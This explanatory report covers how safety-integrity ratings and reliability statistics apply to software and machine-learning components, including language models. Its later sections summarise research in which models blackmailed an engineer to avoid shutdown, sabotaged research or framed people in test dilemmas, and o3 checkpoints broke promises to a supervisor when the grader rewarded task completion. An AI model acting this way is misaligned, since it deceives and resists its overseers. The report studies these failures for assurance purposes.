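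A more common approach is to assume that, if the program is faulty, every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that this is optimistic, even though it means that a faulty program fails on half of all demands on average, because a few successes are enough to rule out most of those values. With P = 0.5 and 1,000 demands without a failure, this assumption gives a 99.95% chance of surviving 1,000 more, while the guaranteed figure is 82.8%. The difference comes entirely from an assumption about q that the assessor has no evidence for.

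Rushby and colleagues use this reasoning to explain how aviation can certify software for hundreds of millions of flights after only about 1,000 test flights. The certifier needs to be confident only about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than the whole life of the aircraft type. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger. This means that the first passengers take part in the test. By the formula above, a P of 0.9 would let the total number of flights double at each stage, with at least a 97.4% chance of no failure during that stage.

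A single failure invalidates the argument, because a program that has failed is not perfect and P drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. When a product that was supposed to be free of design faults fails because of one, its owner normally withdraws it, finds the fault, and makes a new case for the repaired version.

### A simple channel beside a complex one

The Sizewell B reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the original target for the primary system was one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. The secondary system could support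 a stronger claim, which helped to justify relaxing the primary system's target to one in 1,000.

Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to combine such a pair. Let the complex channel fail on one demand in 10,000, and let there be a 1% chance that the simple channel is imperfect. The plant loses its protection only if both fail on the same demand. A perfect simple channel never fails. Assume the worst about an imperfect one, namely that it fails whenever the complex channel does. Then

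probability of failure on demand ≤ 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁶

Engineers can't normally multiply two programs' failure rates to get the probability that both fail, because a demand that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. But imperfection doesn't depend on how hard the demand is, because the simple channel either has a fault or doesn't before the demand arrives.

The result holds only on certain conditions:

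- Either channel must be able to make the plant safe on its own, and the two must share almost no equipment. If both relied on the same inlet valve, the calculation would not cover the valve.
- The simple channel must be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable, and the claim must cover its whole design, including the parts that are not software.
- The complex channel's failure rate needs good evidence of its own, such as realistic statistical testing.
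- The assessor's doubts about one channel must be independent of the doubts about the other.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If both channels take the pressure limit from the same mistaken specification, both will fail. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for the chance of a mistake common to both. They suggest 10⁻⁵, based on a limit British nuclear guidance sets for claims about shared faults. The total becomes 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on the method, gets the same total using one in 1,000 for both the complex channel's failure rate and the simple channel's chance of imperfection. In both examples, C accounts for about 91% of the total.

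Littlewood and Rushby also describe a rule for assessors who can give only confidence levels, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. For example, an assessor might be 95% confident that the complex channel fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the simple channel's chance of imperfection is below one in 10,000. The assessor can then be 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands.

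If the two channels shared no mistakes, a simple channel with a 1% chance of imperfection would be worth a factor of 100, whereas IEC 61508 allows a factor of ten for an independent pair. But claiming the factor of 100 requires justifying the 1% figure.

### Where would an assessor get P?

Bishop calculated how high P would need to be at each SIL using his worst-case formula, N ÷ (e × T), where N is the average number of dangerous faults left in a program and T is 10,000 hours of testing. A high SIL requires N to be well below one. N is then roughly the chance that a given program has a dangerous fault (an average of 0.27 faults per program means roughly a 27% chance), so P is about 1 − N. The last column of the table shows how many similar programs would have to turn out free of dangerous faults to support that P with 95% confidence. These figures come from applying the zero-failure formula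 to programs instead of demands.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | P needed | Similar programs needed, all free of dangerous faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 73% | 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 97.3% | 109 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 99.73% | about 1,100 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 99.97% | about 11,000 |

Bishop suggested that targets like these could replace the standard's lists of techniques. Developers would then have to show that their process meets the target, rather than only that they followed the list. This would make it much clearer what a software SIL means. It would also reveal how little evidence supports the upper levels, since no company has built 11,000 similar safety programs.

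Strigini and Povyakalo describe two ways to estimate P, the probability that a program has no dangerous faults. An organisation can look at its earlier products, if they were about as complex and came from the same process. Or it can combine the usual number of faults in a new program with the share that its checks catch. For example, if a program of this size normally starts with five dangerous faults and the checks find 99% of them, an average of 0.05 remain, and P is about 0.95.

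Both methods depend on knowing which earlier programs ended up without faults, and nobody can know this for certain. Years without a failure show only that any remaining fault rarely causes one. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore treat such programs as having a very small failure rate instead of zero. The predictions can still be useful if that rate is small enough to make failure unlikely over the demands ahead.

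The larger problem is that few organisations have the records. *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* (Strigini and Fenton, 1996) illustrates with invented figures how good records could be used. In its example, a mediocre process leaves a 21% risk that a program fails more often than once per 10,000 demands. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the risk falls to 5%. With a better process, the risk starts at 5% and falls to 1% after the same tests. To replace these figures with real ones, a company would need statistics on how reliable each process's products were.

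Without records, assessors must rely on judgement. An assessor is well calibrated if about nine in ten of the programs they give a P of 0.9 are perfect. People learn calibration by making many predictions and soon finding out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A software assessor sees few products and may never find out which of them were perfect. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes an exercise in which 12 experts judged how likely one system was to fail. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The averages of the other nine seemed to spread over two or three orders of magnitude, even though the experts had discussed the system and revised their estimates.

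Littlewood and Rushby think a chance of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 is credible for well-checked simple software, but they admit that nobody has experience assessing such numbers. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers to estimate, out of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives, how many would ever fail because of the faults those objectives target. The answers would still be opinions, but others could later compare them with how many systems failed.

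### When nobody believes in perfection

A large trained model is very unlikely to be perfect. The simple channel might be perfect because it does very little and engineers can check all of it, whereas a large model does a great deal and its developers already know that it makes mistakes. A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, so a harmful answer can be extremely unlikely without being impossible. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, point out that a model is perfectly robust only if it withstands every possible disturbance of every input, which will very rarely be achievable. For self-driving cars, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats known fatal failures as a reason to aim for "safe enough" instead of perfection.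 A simple checker around a model might be perfect, but for the model itself P is close to zero. At P = 0.0001, the guaranteed minimum chance of repeating a clean record is only 2%.

The assessor needs to start instead from the belief that the system does fail, but very rarely. Bishop and colleagues think this belief is much harder to justify, and they expect experts to be less comfortable arguing for it. An expert can reasonably argue that a simple, formally checked design may be completely correct. Arguing that a system is too complex to be correct but almost never fails takes quite different evidence.

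They also show how expensive doubt is. Suppose that an assessor has a doubt x about the claim that a program's probability of failure is below y. In the worst case, the program fails at exactly the rate y if the claim is true, and on every demand if it is false. The chance that it fails on the next demand is then

x + y − xy

An assessor who believes that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most one in 10,000 must be 99.91% confident of that to be sure of a probability below one in 1,000. If the assessor is 99% confident that the probability is at most one in 2,000, the worst case is about one in 95 before any testing and improves to about one in 1,750 after 50 demands without a failure. But it never gets better than one in 2,000, however long the failure-free record.

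Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. Their assessor begins with a confidence θ that the rate of fatal accidents is no higher than a very small value ε, and wants to become 95% confident that it is below a less demanding limit p. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε if the assessor's belief is right and only just above p if it is wrong. The odds in favour of the belief start at θ ÷ (1 − θ), and n miles without a death multiply them by about e^((p − ε)n). Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the number of miles needed is

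n ≈ (ln 19 − ln(θ ÷ (1 − θ))) ÷ (p − ε)

They set p at the 2013 rate for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε at a hundredth of that. The table gives their results for θ = 0.1 and 0.9, and adds two more values from the same formula.

| Confidence before road testing, θ | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | none |

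The ordinary zero-failure rule, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million miles. An assessor who gives even odds that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs almost as many. An assessor who is 90% confident needs only a quarter as many, and one who is 95% confident needs no road test, because prior belief has replaced measurement. The quality of the evidence for θ, the assessor's prior confidence, therefore matters a great deal.

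Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for this confidence. Much of it could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. Simulation and the historical record of similar systems could also help. Dong and colleagues propose evidence about the trained component itself. Their method for classifiers estimates how often small changes to an input lead to a wrong answer in different parts of the input space, and combines this with how often the system will meet each part in use. Most of this is product evidence. A record that the right people reviewed the training plan would contribute little to a belief about ε unless earlier models with similar records had failed that rarely.

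This kind of argument can still be made after known failures, unlike a claim of perfection, but it then requires far more testing. If 43 people had died in testing, a conventional statistical test would need about 5 billion miles to show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues' method, with θ = 0.9, would need 79 billion.

Each update also requires more driving. Suppose that one version of a car has driven the required 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the next version is at least as safe, that version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the first version did, because the strong belief about ε applied only to the first version. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit when a vehicle moves to a new environment. In its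 example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old environment raise confidence about the new one from 84% to 90%, where it levels off.

The calculations also assume that the outcome of one mile or demand does not affect the next. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites work showing that even small departures from this assumption can change the results significantly. It adds that a starting belief that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another, so an assessor must work out the worst case again for each new claim.

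If a language model receives a billion prompts a day, supporting a claim of less than one severe failure a year would take about a trillion prompts without a severe failure. Zhao and colleagues' formula would reduce that to about 275 billion if an assessor were already 90% confident that the true rate was 100 times lower than the claimed limit, or one failure in 36.5 trillion prompts. But the assessor would first need a reason for that confidence. Careful reviews and independent approval may well make severe failures rarer, but nobody has the records to show that they bring the rate down to one in 36.5 trillion.

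## How do safety standards treat machine learning components?

Standards committees have had to decide whether a rating earned mainly through good development work can cover a component that learned its behaviour from data. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely addresses the question. It mentions artificial intelligence as a way for a running system to correct its own faults, and recommends against this use at SIL 2 and above. The third edition covers AI explicitly but leaves most of the detail to other documents.

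### The third edition

Voting on the final draft of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and the IEC had apparently not published the standard by early December. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the release date.

The new edition has more detailed requirements on staff competence and an annex on independence. In the 2025 draft, the annex has separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment.

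Another change clarifies that a SIL is the target required of a whole safety function, while a systematic capability (SC) rating describes what one element has achieved. According to a note in the IEC draft, applying the standard to part of a safety function does not give that part a final SIL. A company that sold a trained model for the tank's trip could therefore claim at most an SC for it, and the plant's owner would still have to show that the whole trip reached its SIL.

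In the draft's introduction, the committee accepts that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failure. But it lets a developer who has met every requirement claim that the target failure rate "can be considered to be achieved". This permission is not a finding about how often such systems fail, and for a learned component it is useful only if there are suitable requirements to meet.

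### Three classes of technology

To decide which AI the standard covers, the committee borrowed a scheme from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that ISO and the IEC published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards later adopted the same text as an Indian standard. The report is informative and sets no binding requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes, shown here with illustrative examples:

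| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards | A formula from a known physical law, with a few coefficients fitted to data |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that give the technology the properties it needs | A small neural network that reads a fixed set of sensors within known ranges |
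| III | Existing standards are not enough, and engineers cannot identify other methods that would be | A large model that accepts almost any text |

The reasoning depends on how well people understand the thing being modelled. If scientists know how pressure depends on temperature in the tank, engineers can compare a fitted model with that knowledge and see whether anything is missing. But developers often use machine learning because no scientific model exists, so they have little except the data to check the result against.

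The scheme also has a second scale, for how the AI is used. TR 5469 defines six levels, which could apply to the tank as follows:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A model decides when to close the inlet valve |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for signs that the pressure sensor is drifting |
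| B1 | Helps only with development, but the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A model writes the trip's program |
| B2 | Helps only with development, and the function cannot make decisions automatically | A model helps write a diagnostic display |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model runs the outlet valve in normal operation |
| D | Works outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two | A model drafts maintenance reports on another computer |

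Level C deserves more attention than its place near the bottom suggests. In the original design, the outlet valve wrongly closed about once a year, and the trip and the relief valve together made an explosion 1,000 times rarer than that. Suppose that a learned controller now closes the valve wrongly five times a year. The yearly frequency of an explosion becomes

5 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/200

That is five times what the plant can tolerate, although nobody has changed the trip.

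KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* criticised the scheme while it was still in draft. KAN is a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. KAN objected that the usage levels do not account for the risk from the whole system, so a model inside a safety function gets the same level whether its failure could bruise a finger or destroy a plant. This omission matters less when engineers use the scheme within IEC 61508, because they use a separate hazard analysis to set the SIL.

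KAN's other, more serious objection is that the technology class depends solely on whether the AI complies with existing or future safety standards, and existing standards hardly dealt with AI at the time. A new standard could therefore move a component from one class to another even if nobody had changed the component or learned more about its failures.

### What the new scope covers

The 2025 draft of Part 1 applies the standard to Class I software. This adds little, since Class I is defined as AI that existing safety standards can handle. For Class II, the draft requires developers to meet the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440.

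The draft has no corresponding statement for Class III software. A note says only that the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any of the three classes. The scope of the IEC's draft of Part 3, which covers software, is less clear. It mentions Classes II and III in a sentence that lacks a verb, so a reader can't tell whether the committee meant to include or exclude them.

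That wording was open to change. The summary of the final draft confirms that the scope clarifies AI's position by technology class and the standard relies on outside guidance for further detail, so most of the practical demands on developers of learned software will come from TS 22440.

A joint working group of the international committees for AI and for functional safety is writing TS 22440 in three parts. Part 1 contains requirements for use with functional safety standards, Part 2 guidance, and Part 3 examples. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any part by early December. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, it may direct developers of Class II software to requirements that are not yet final.

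An assessor would probably put a large language model in Class III. Its users can type almost anything, nobody has completely specified the right answers, and engineers know of no set of methods that would show its answers to be safe enough. The assessor could still calculate how often the servers running it would have a dangerous hardware fault, but that rate would not include harmful answers the model gives while the hardware is working correctly.

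Under the 2025 wording, a developer would therefore have no route to an SC rating for a language model that decides when to close the tank's valve. The plant could still use a language model in other ways, such as drafting reports at Level D. The model could also help write the trip's program, because the result is ordinary code that engineers can review and test by the usual methods. The draft of Part 4 defines "direct verification" of a tool's output as verification that does not depend on any other software tool. An engineer reading the generated code line by line meets this definition.

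Even specialists who discuss TR 5469 have kept to systems narrower than language models. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the report, expressly excludes language models. It describes flight experiments from the early 2000s with a modified F-15 fighter, whose adaptive controls were meant to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. Engineers can state fairly precisely what that system should do and test whether it does it, which they can't do for a model that answers any question.

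### How would an engineer build a Class II component?

Ordinary safety software starts from a specification, and engineers can check each later step against it. A learned component often has no full specification, because training examples take its place. TR 5469 lists further obstacles to checking learned components: engineers can't easily isolate the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, tests cover only a small part of the inputs the network may receive, and its operating environment may change after training.

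When developers can't directly show compliance with existing standards, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage, the developer chooses the properties that matter for safety and sets criteria for accepting the result. For a model that predicts the tank's pressure, the data might have to include fast pressure rises as well as slow ones. The trained model might have to stay within a stated error on readings that weren't used in training, and the finished system might have to close the valve within two seconds.

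Besides these tests of the product, the report covers the development process, including how to match the steps of AI development to the safety lifecycle and how to analyse what could go wrong during training. It warns against letting a model keep learning in service, because its behaviour then moves away from what engineers tested.

*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) sets out the steps that a process plant would have to add to its lifecycle to use AI. Engineers first decide what the AI will do and analyse the new hazards it brings. They then write requirements for it, prepare the data, and train and test the model. Once it is in service, they monitor its inputs and outputs and decide when to retrain it. A retrained model has to go through the earlier checks again. Existing functional safety standards do not cover these steps, though some of their methods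 may help. Myklebust and colleagues expect that plants will rarely put AI inside a safety function.

They also describe an architecture, adapted from TR 5469, in which a supervisor compares the learned component's outputs with a range known to be safe. If an output falls outside the range, the supervisor can restrict it or switch to a backup, which may do little more than bring the plant to a safe state. At the tank, a model could predict a dangerous pressure rise early and close the valve gently, while a simple circuit would close it at a fixed pressure whatever the model predicted.

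This arrangement resembles the pairing of a complex channel with a simple one that might be perfect. If the circuit can prevent every explosion on its own, the owner can base the SIL claim on the circuit and treat the model as an extra. The design works because a fixed pressure limit is easy to state. A supervisor for a language model would have to recognise harmful answers, which may need another large model with its own faults.

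The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, takes a similar view of the standards. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) identifies a "gap" in showing that AI meets conventional good practice, because AI developers use methods so different from those in the standards. The institution expects developers to fill the gap with other safety arguments, and organises its advice under ten headings, from data and security to maintenance and human factors. It also notes that AI has no agreed norms yet for good safety practice.

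### Cars, aircraft and the York method

Such an argument usually takes the form of an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Myklebust and colleagues compare it to arguing a case in court. The developer has to explain why each piece of evidence supports the conclusion, whereas a table of recommended techniques leaves that reasoning to the committee that wrote it.

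The car industry has gone furthest towards its own standard for machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, is a specification in its final draft. It supplements both ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 for cars, and a second standard, which covers functions that work as designed but perform too poorly to be safe. A camera system that fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun may have no broken part or coding error, so it falls mainly under the second standard.

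PAS 8800 prescribes both process and product measures. On the process side, developers must manage each dataset through its own lifecycle and justify their confidence in the tools they use for training. On the product side, they derive safety requirements for the AI, test it against them, and monitor it on the road. They then combine the evidence in an assurance argument.

Standards for data also cover both measurement and management. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey, lists an ISO/IEC series on data quality for machine learning, with one part on measuring quality and others on managing it. Ways to measure the trained system are less settled. In February 2026, ISO registered proposals for two new parts of PAS 8800, on definitions and on general requirements (ISO, 2026). A separate project on metrics for evaluating the safety of AI in road vehicles began only in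 June 2026, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Carmakers therefore had a published process for AI safety before their committee had agreed on how to measure the result.

Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, engineers trace every line of code to a requirement and run tests until they have exercised all of it. A neural network can pass both checks easily. Its code consists mostly of multiplications and additions that meet the requirement to run the network, and a handful of inputs may exercise every line. But the behaviour that matters comes from the weights, the numbers set during training, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

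The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to assuring machine learning components "learning assurance". Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V in the middle, making a W. Developers first define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data represent them. They then train the model and check it, and check it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its outputs.

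Learning assurance is mainly a process, but EASA also expects evidence about the trained model. The developer has to show that the model generalises, meaning that it performs about as well on new data as on its training data, and that it remains stable under small disturbances. A statistical guarantee of generalisation applies only to new data from the same source as the training data, so it has the same weakness as a failure rate measured with the wrong operational profile.

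European and American industry groups have been writing joint guidance to go with such rules, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists it under an earlier number as a "Process Standard" for developing and approving aeronautical products that contain AI. The guidance emphasizes process, but such a process also has to produce test results for the finished product.

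In 2021, researchers at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method that is not tied to one industry. The researchers included Habli and Hawkins, who had earlier objected to inferring a failure rate from a well-run process. AMLAS has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage comes with a template for the part of the assurance case that it should support.

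For example, a team building a pedestrian detector would start with what the car must do to avoid hitting someone, then work out how accurately the detector has to locate a person, and in what light and weather. The people who verify the model use data that its developers have not seen, because developers who know the test images may raise the score on those images without improving the detector in general. AMLAS prescribes a process for producing and explaining evidence about the product. It doesn't set one failure rate that every detector must meet, so the strength of the final claim depends on the requirements the team chose and on whether the tests show that the detector meets them.

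### Do learned components have failure rates?

In 2023 Ganesh Pai, an aviation safety researcher, asked other safety engineers this question. The answer affects whether a learned component belongs in the SIL calculation or only in the part that IEC 61508 leaves to judgement.

Like other software, a trained network fails systematically but still has a probability of failure for a given operational profile. But developers of learned components, unlike those of other software, expect some errors from the start and routinely count them.

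An engineer could use that count. Suppose that a learned model, instead of a fixed limit, decides when to close the tank's inlet valve. The hardware of the original trip had a probability of failure on demand of 0.0074, and SIL 2 requires a total below 0.01. That leaves

0.01 − 0.0074 = 0.0026

for the model's own mistakes. By the zero-failure rule, testers would need about 1,150 realistic demands without a mistake to support this figure with 95% confidence. For the reworked trip at SIL 3, whose hardware is much better, they would need about 3,400. A good simulator could supply either number in a few days, if its pressure readings were realistic enough.

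IEC 61508 does not require this sum, because its calculation has no term for software. A 2020 proposal on machine learning listed three separate options for a learned component: assessing the development process, measuring the rate of dangerous failures, and showing that the component is proven in use. A single SC rating would not show which option had been used.

However, it would be a mistake to treat the options as interchangeable, because a developer whose model had failed too many tests could choose the process assessment instead, and the buyer would never see how many it had failed. At SIL 2, measuring the failure rate of a simple function like the tank's is easy enough that developers should do it even if they have a good process record.

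## Do the assumptions behind the rating hold for trained models?

Testing can settle a good deal about a small learned component like the tank's, but for the severe failures of a large language model an assessor would have to rely much more on evidence about how the developer built it. For conventional software, such as the controller's, this kind of evidence counts because assessors accept six assumptions:

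- Somebody has specified the intended behaviour, such as the pressure at which the valve must close.
- Each technique blocks a known way for faults to enter. A second engineer checks the units because engineers sometimes mix them up.
- Experience shows that the technique works. Checks like this have caught such mistakes before.
- The assessed element stays the same. The controller at the plant runs the program that the assessor examined.
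- Separately made elements fail independently enough. When one sensor misreads the pressure, a sensor of another design usually doesn't.
- The element does not respond to being assessed. The controller closes the valve in the same way whether or not an inspector is there.

The technique tables in IEC 61508, its treatment of changes and its extra level for redundant elements all depend on these assumptions, although the standard does not list them in this form. Even for conventional software, the assumptions are not all well supported, since nobody has shown that each stricter level of process makes failures ten times rarer.

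### A specification in prose

The most important part of the trip's specification fits in one sentence, and a tester can check every movement of the valve against it. For Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, the closest equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a prose description of the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends. A document like this can't specify the right answer to every prompt, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether a given answer complies.

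Anthropic had this difficulty with one of its own tools, the preference model that scores answers during its normal training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used the model to select examples of good behaviour in ethical dilemmas as training data. These examples worked even less well than ones that had only passed a check for unethical actions. The researchers concluded that the preference model was a poor guide to good behaviour in such situations.

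A prose specification can still improve training. The same researchers got much better results when a model rewrote each training answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Engineers can also write precise requirements for a narrow component, such as a Class II network that reads a few sensors. But for most of what a general-purpose model does, testers have a description of good behaviour without a clear pass mark.

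### How faults get in

Each technique in the standard's tables guards against mistakes that engineers know from experience, but developers of language models are still learning which mistakes are likely.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible for this behaviour in the Claude 4 models. They also considered whether the safety training had rewarded it by accident, or whether it had spread from other training. Nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the models were using software tools on their own. The researchers think that, without relevant training, a model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts like an AI in science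 fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Developers can now guard against this gap. Anthropic found that adding tool descriptions to its safety-training conversations helped, even though the model didn't need the tools. But the earlier training had been good enough while people mostly chatted with the models. The gap became important only when people began using them differently, and a checklist written for chatbots would probably have missed it.

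### Do the training techniques work?

Developers who know how a fault got in still need a way to remove it. Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas like those in the test. Each test scenario gives the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had behaved well.

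They then tried responses that also explained the ethical reasoning. Finally, they replaced the dilemmas with ordinary conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and asks for advice.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Misaligned behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
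| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice data produced the same score as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth as many tokens. It also improved the model's behaviour on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits.

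Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. It had trained the model on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Suppose a technique table for AI had a row for training models to refuse unethical shortcuts. Developers whose models misbehaved in 15%, 3% and 1% of tests could all tick that row. The table also would not show whether the 1% rate came from a remedy that works only on the test. Kutasov and colleagues consider such remedies risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

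A technique that works at one company may not work at another. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score when a model attempts tasks.

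OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports different results from a related method. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs made no substantial difference.

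*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) comes from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Some remedies do work beyond the tests used to develop them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, including on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. However, public benchmarks already measure these failures, and an assessor most needs process evidence for failures that nobody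 can measure well.

Training can also introduce a fault. A model might learn to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its work, instead of doing what its developers want. The two are hard to tell apart because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needs the tool to finish the task.

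They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one run of reinforcement learning. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often two of these versions broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
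| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied by test. None of these versions had received safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 model that OpenAI released. They do show why an assessor can't rely on good training scores alone. A model that is honest only when it expects a reward for honesty could earn the same scores as one that is reliably honest.

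### One version at a time

A developer can freeze a model's weights and copy them exactly, so the model that the assessor examines can be the one that people use. In this respect, a trained model is like any other program.

The assessor has to examine the final version of the model, because a developer's evidence that a technique worked halfway through a training run may not apply to the finished model. The results for o3 changed greatly within a single run, and OpenAI found that later training could erase the effect of earlier training.

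The weights also only partly determine a model's behaviour. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that comparisons between AI agents should cover the complete configuration, including the instructions, memory, tools and surrounding software. Even changing the AI's name in a story changed how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved. A business that builds an agent on a purchased model may change all of these.

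A model's rating could apply only to stated instructions and tools, just as a sensor's rating holds only under the conditions in its safety manual. Any other configuration, or new weights, would need another assessment. This rule is workable for an agent with one fixed job, but would exclude much of what people now do with general-purpose models.

### Do separate models fail together?

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working from the same specification without communicating, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on one million random inputs and found that programs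 failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict. The same team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in certain geometric calculations.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the programmers. The agents, which used 23 models, wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed an initial screening of 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the next million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

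The researchers also combined the programs in every possible group of three, with a majority vote deciding each output. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed.

IEC 61508 allows one extra level for two sufficiently independent elements, which corresponds to ten times fewer failures. If each element fails with probability p, and the second also fails on a share s of the occasions when the first fails, then

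probability that both fail = p × s

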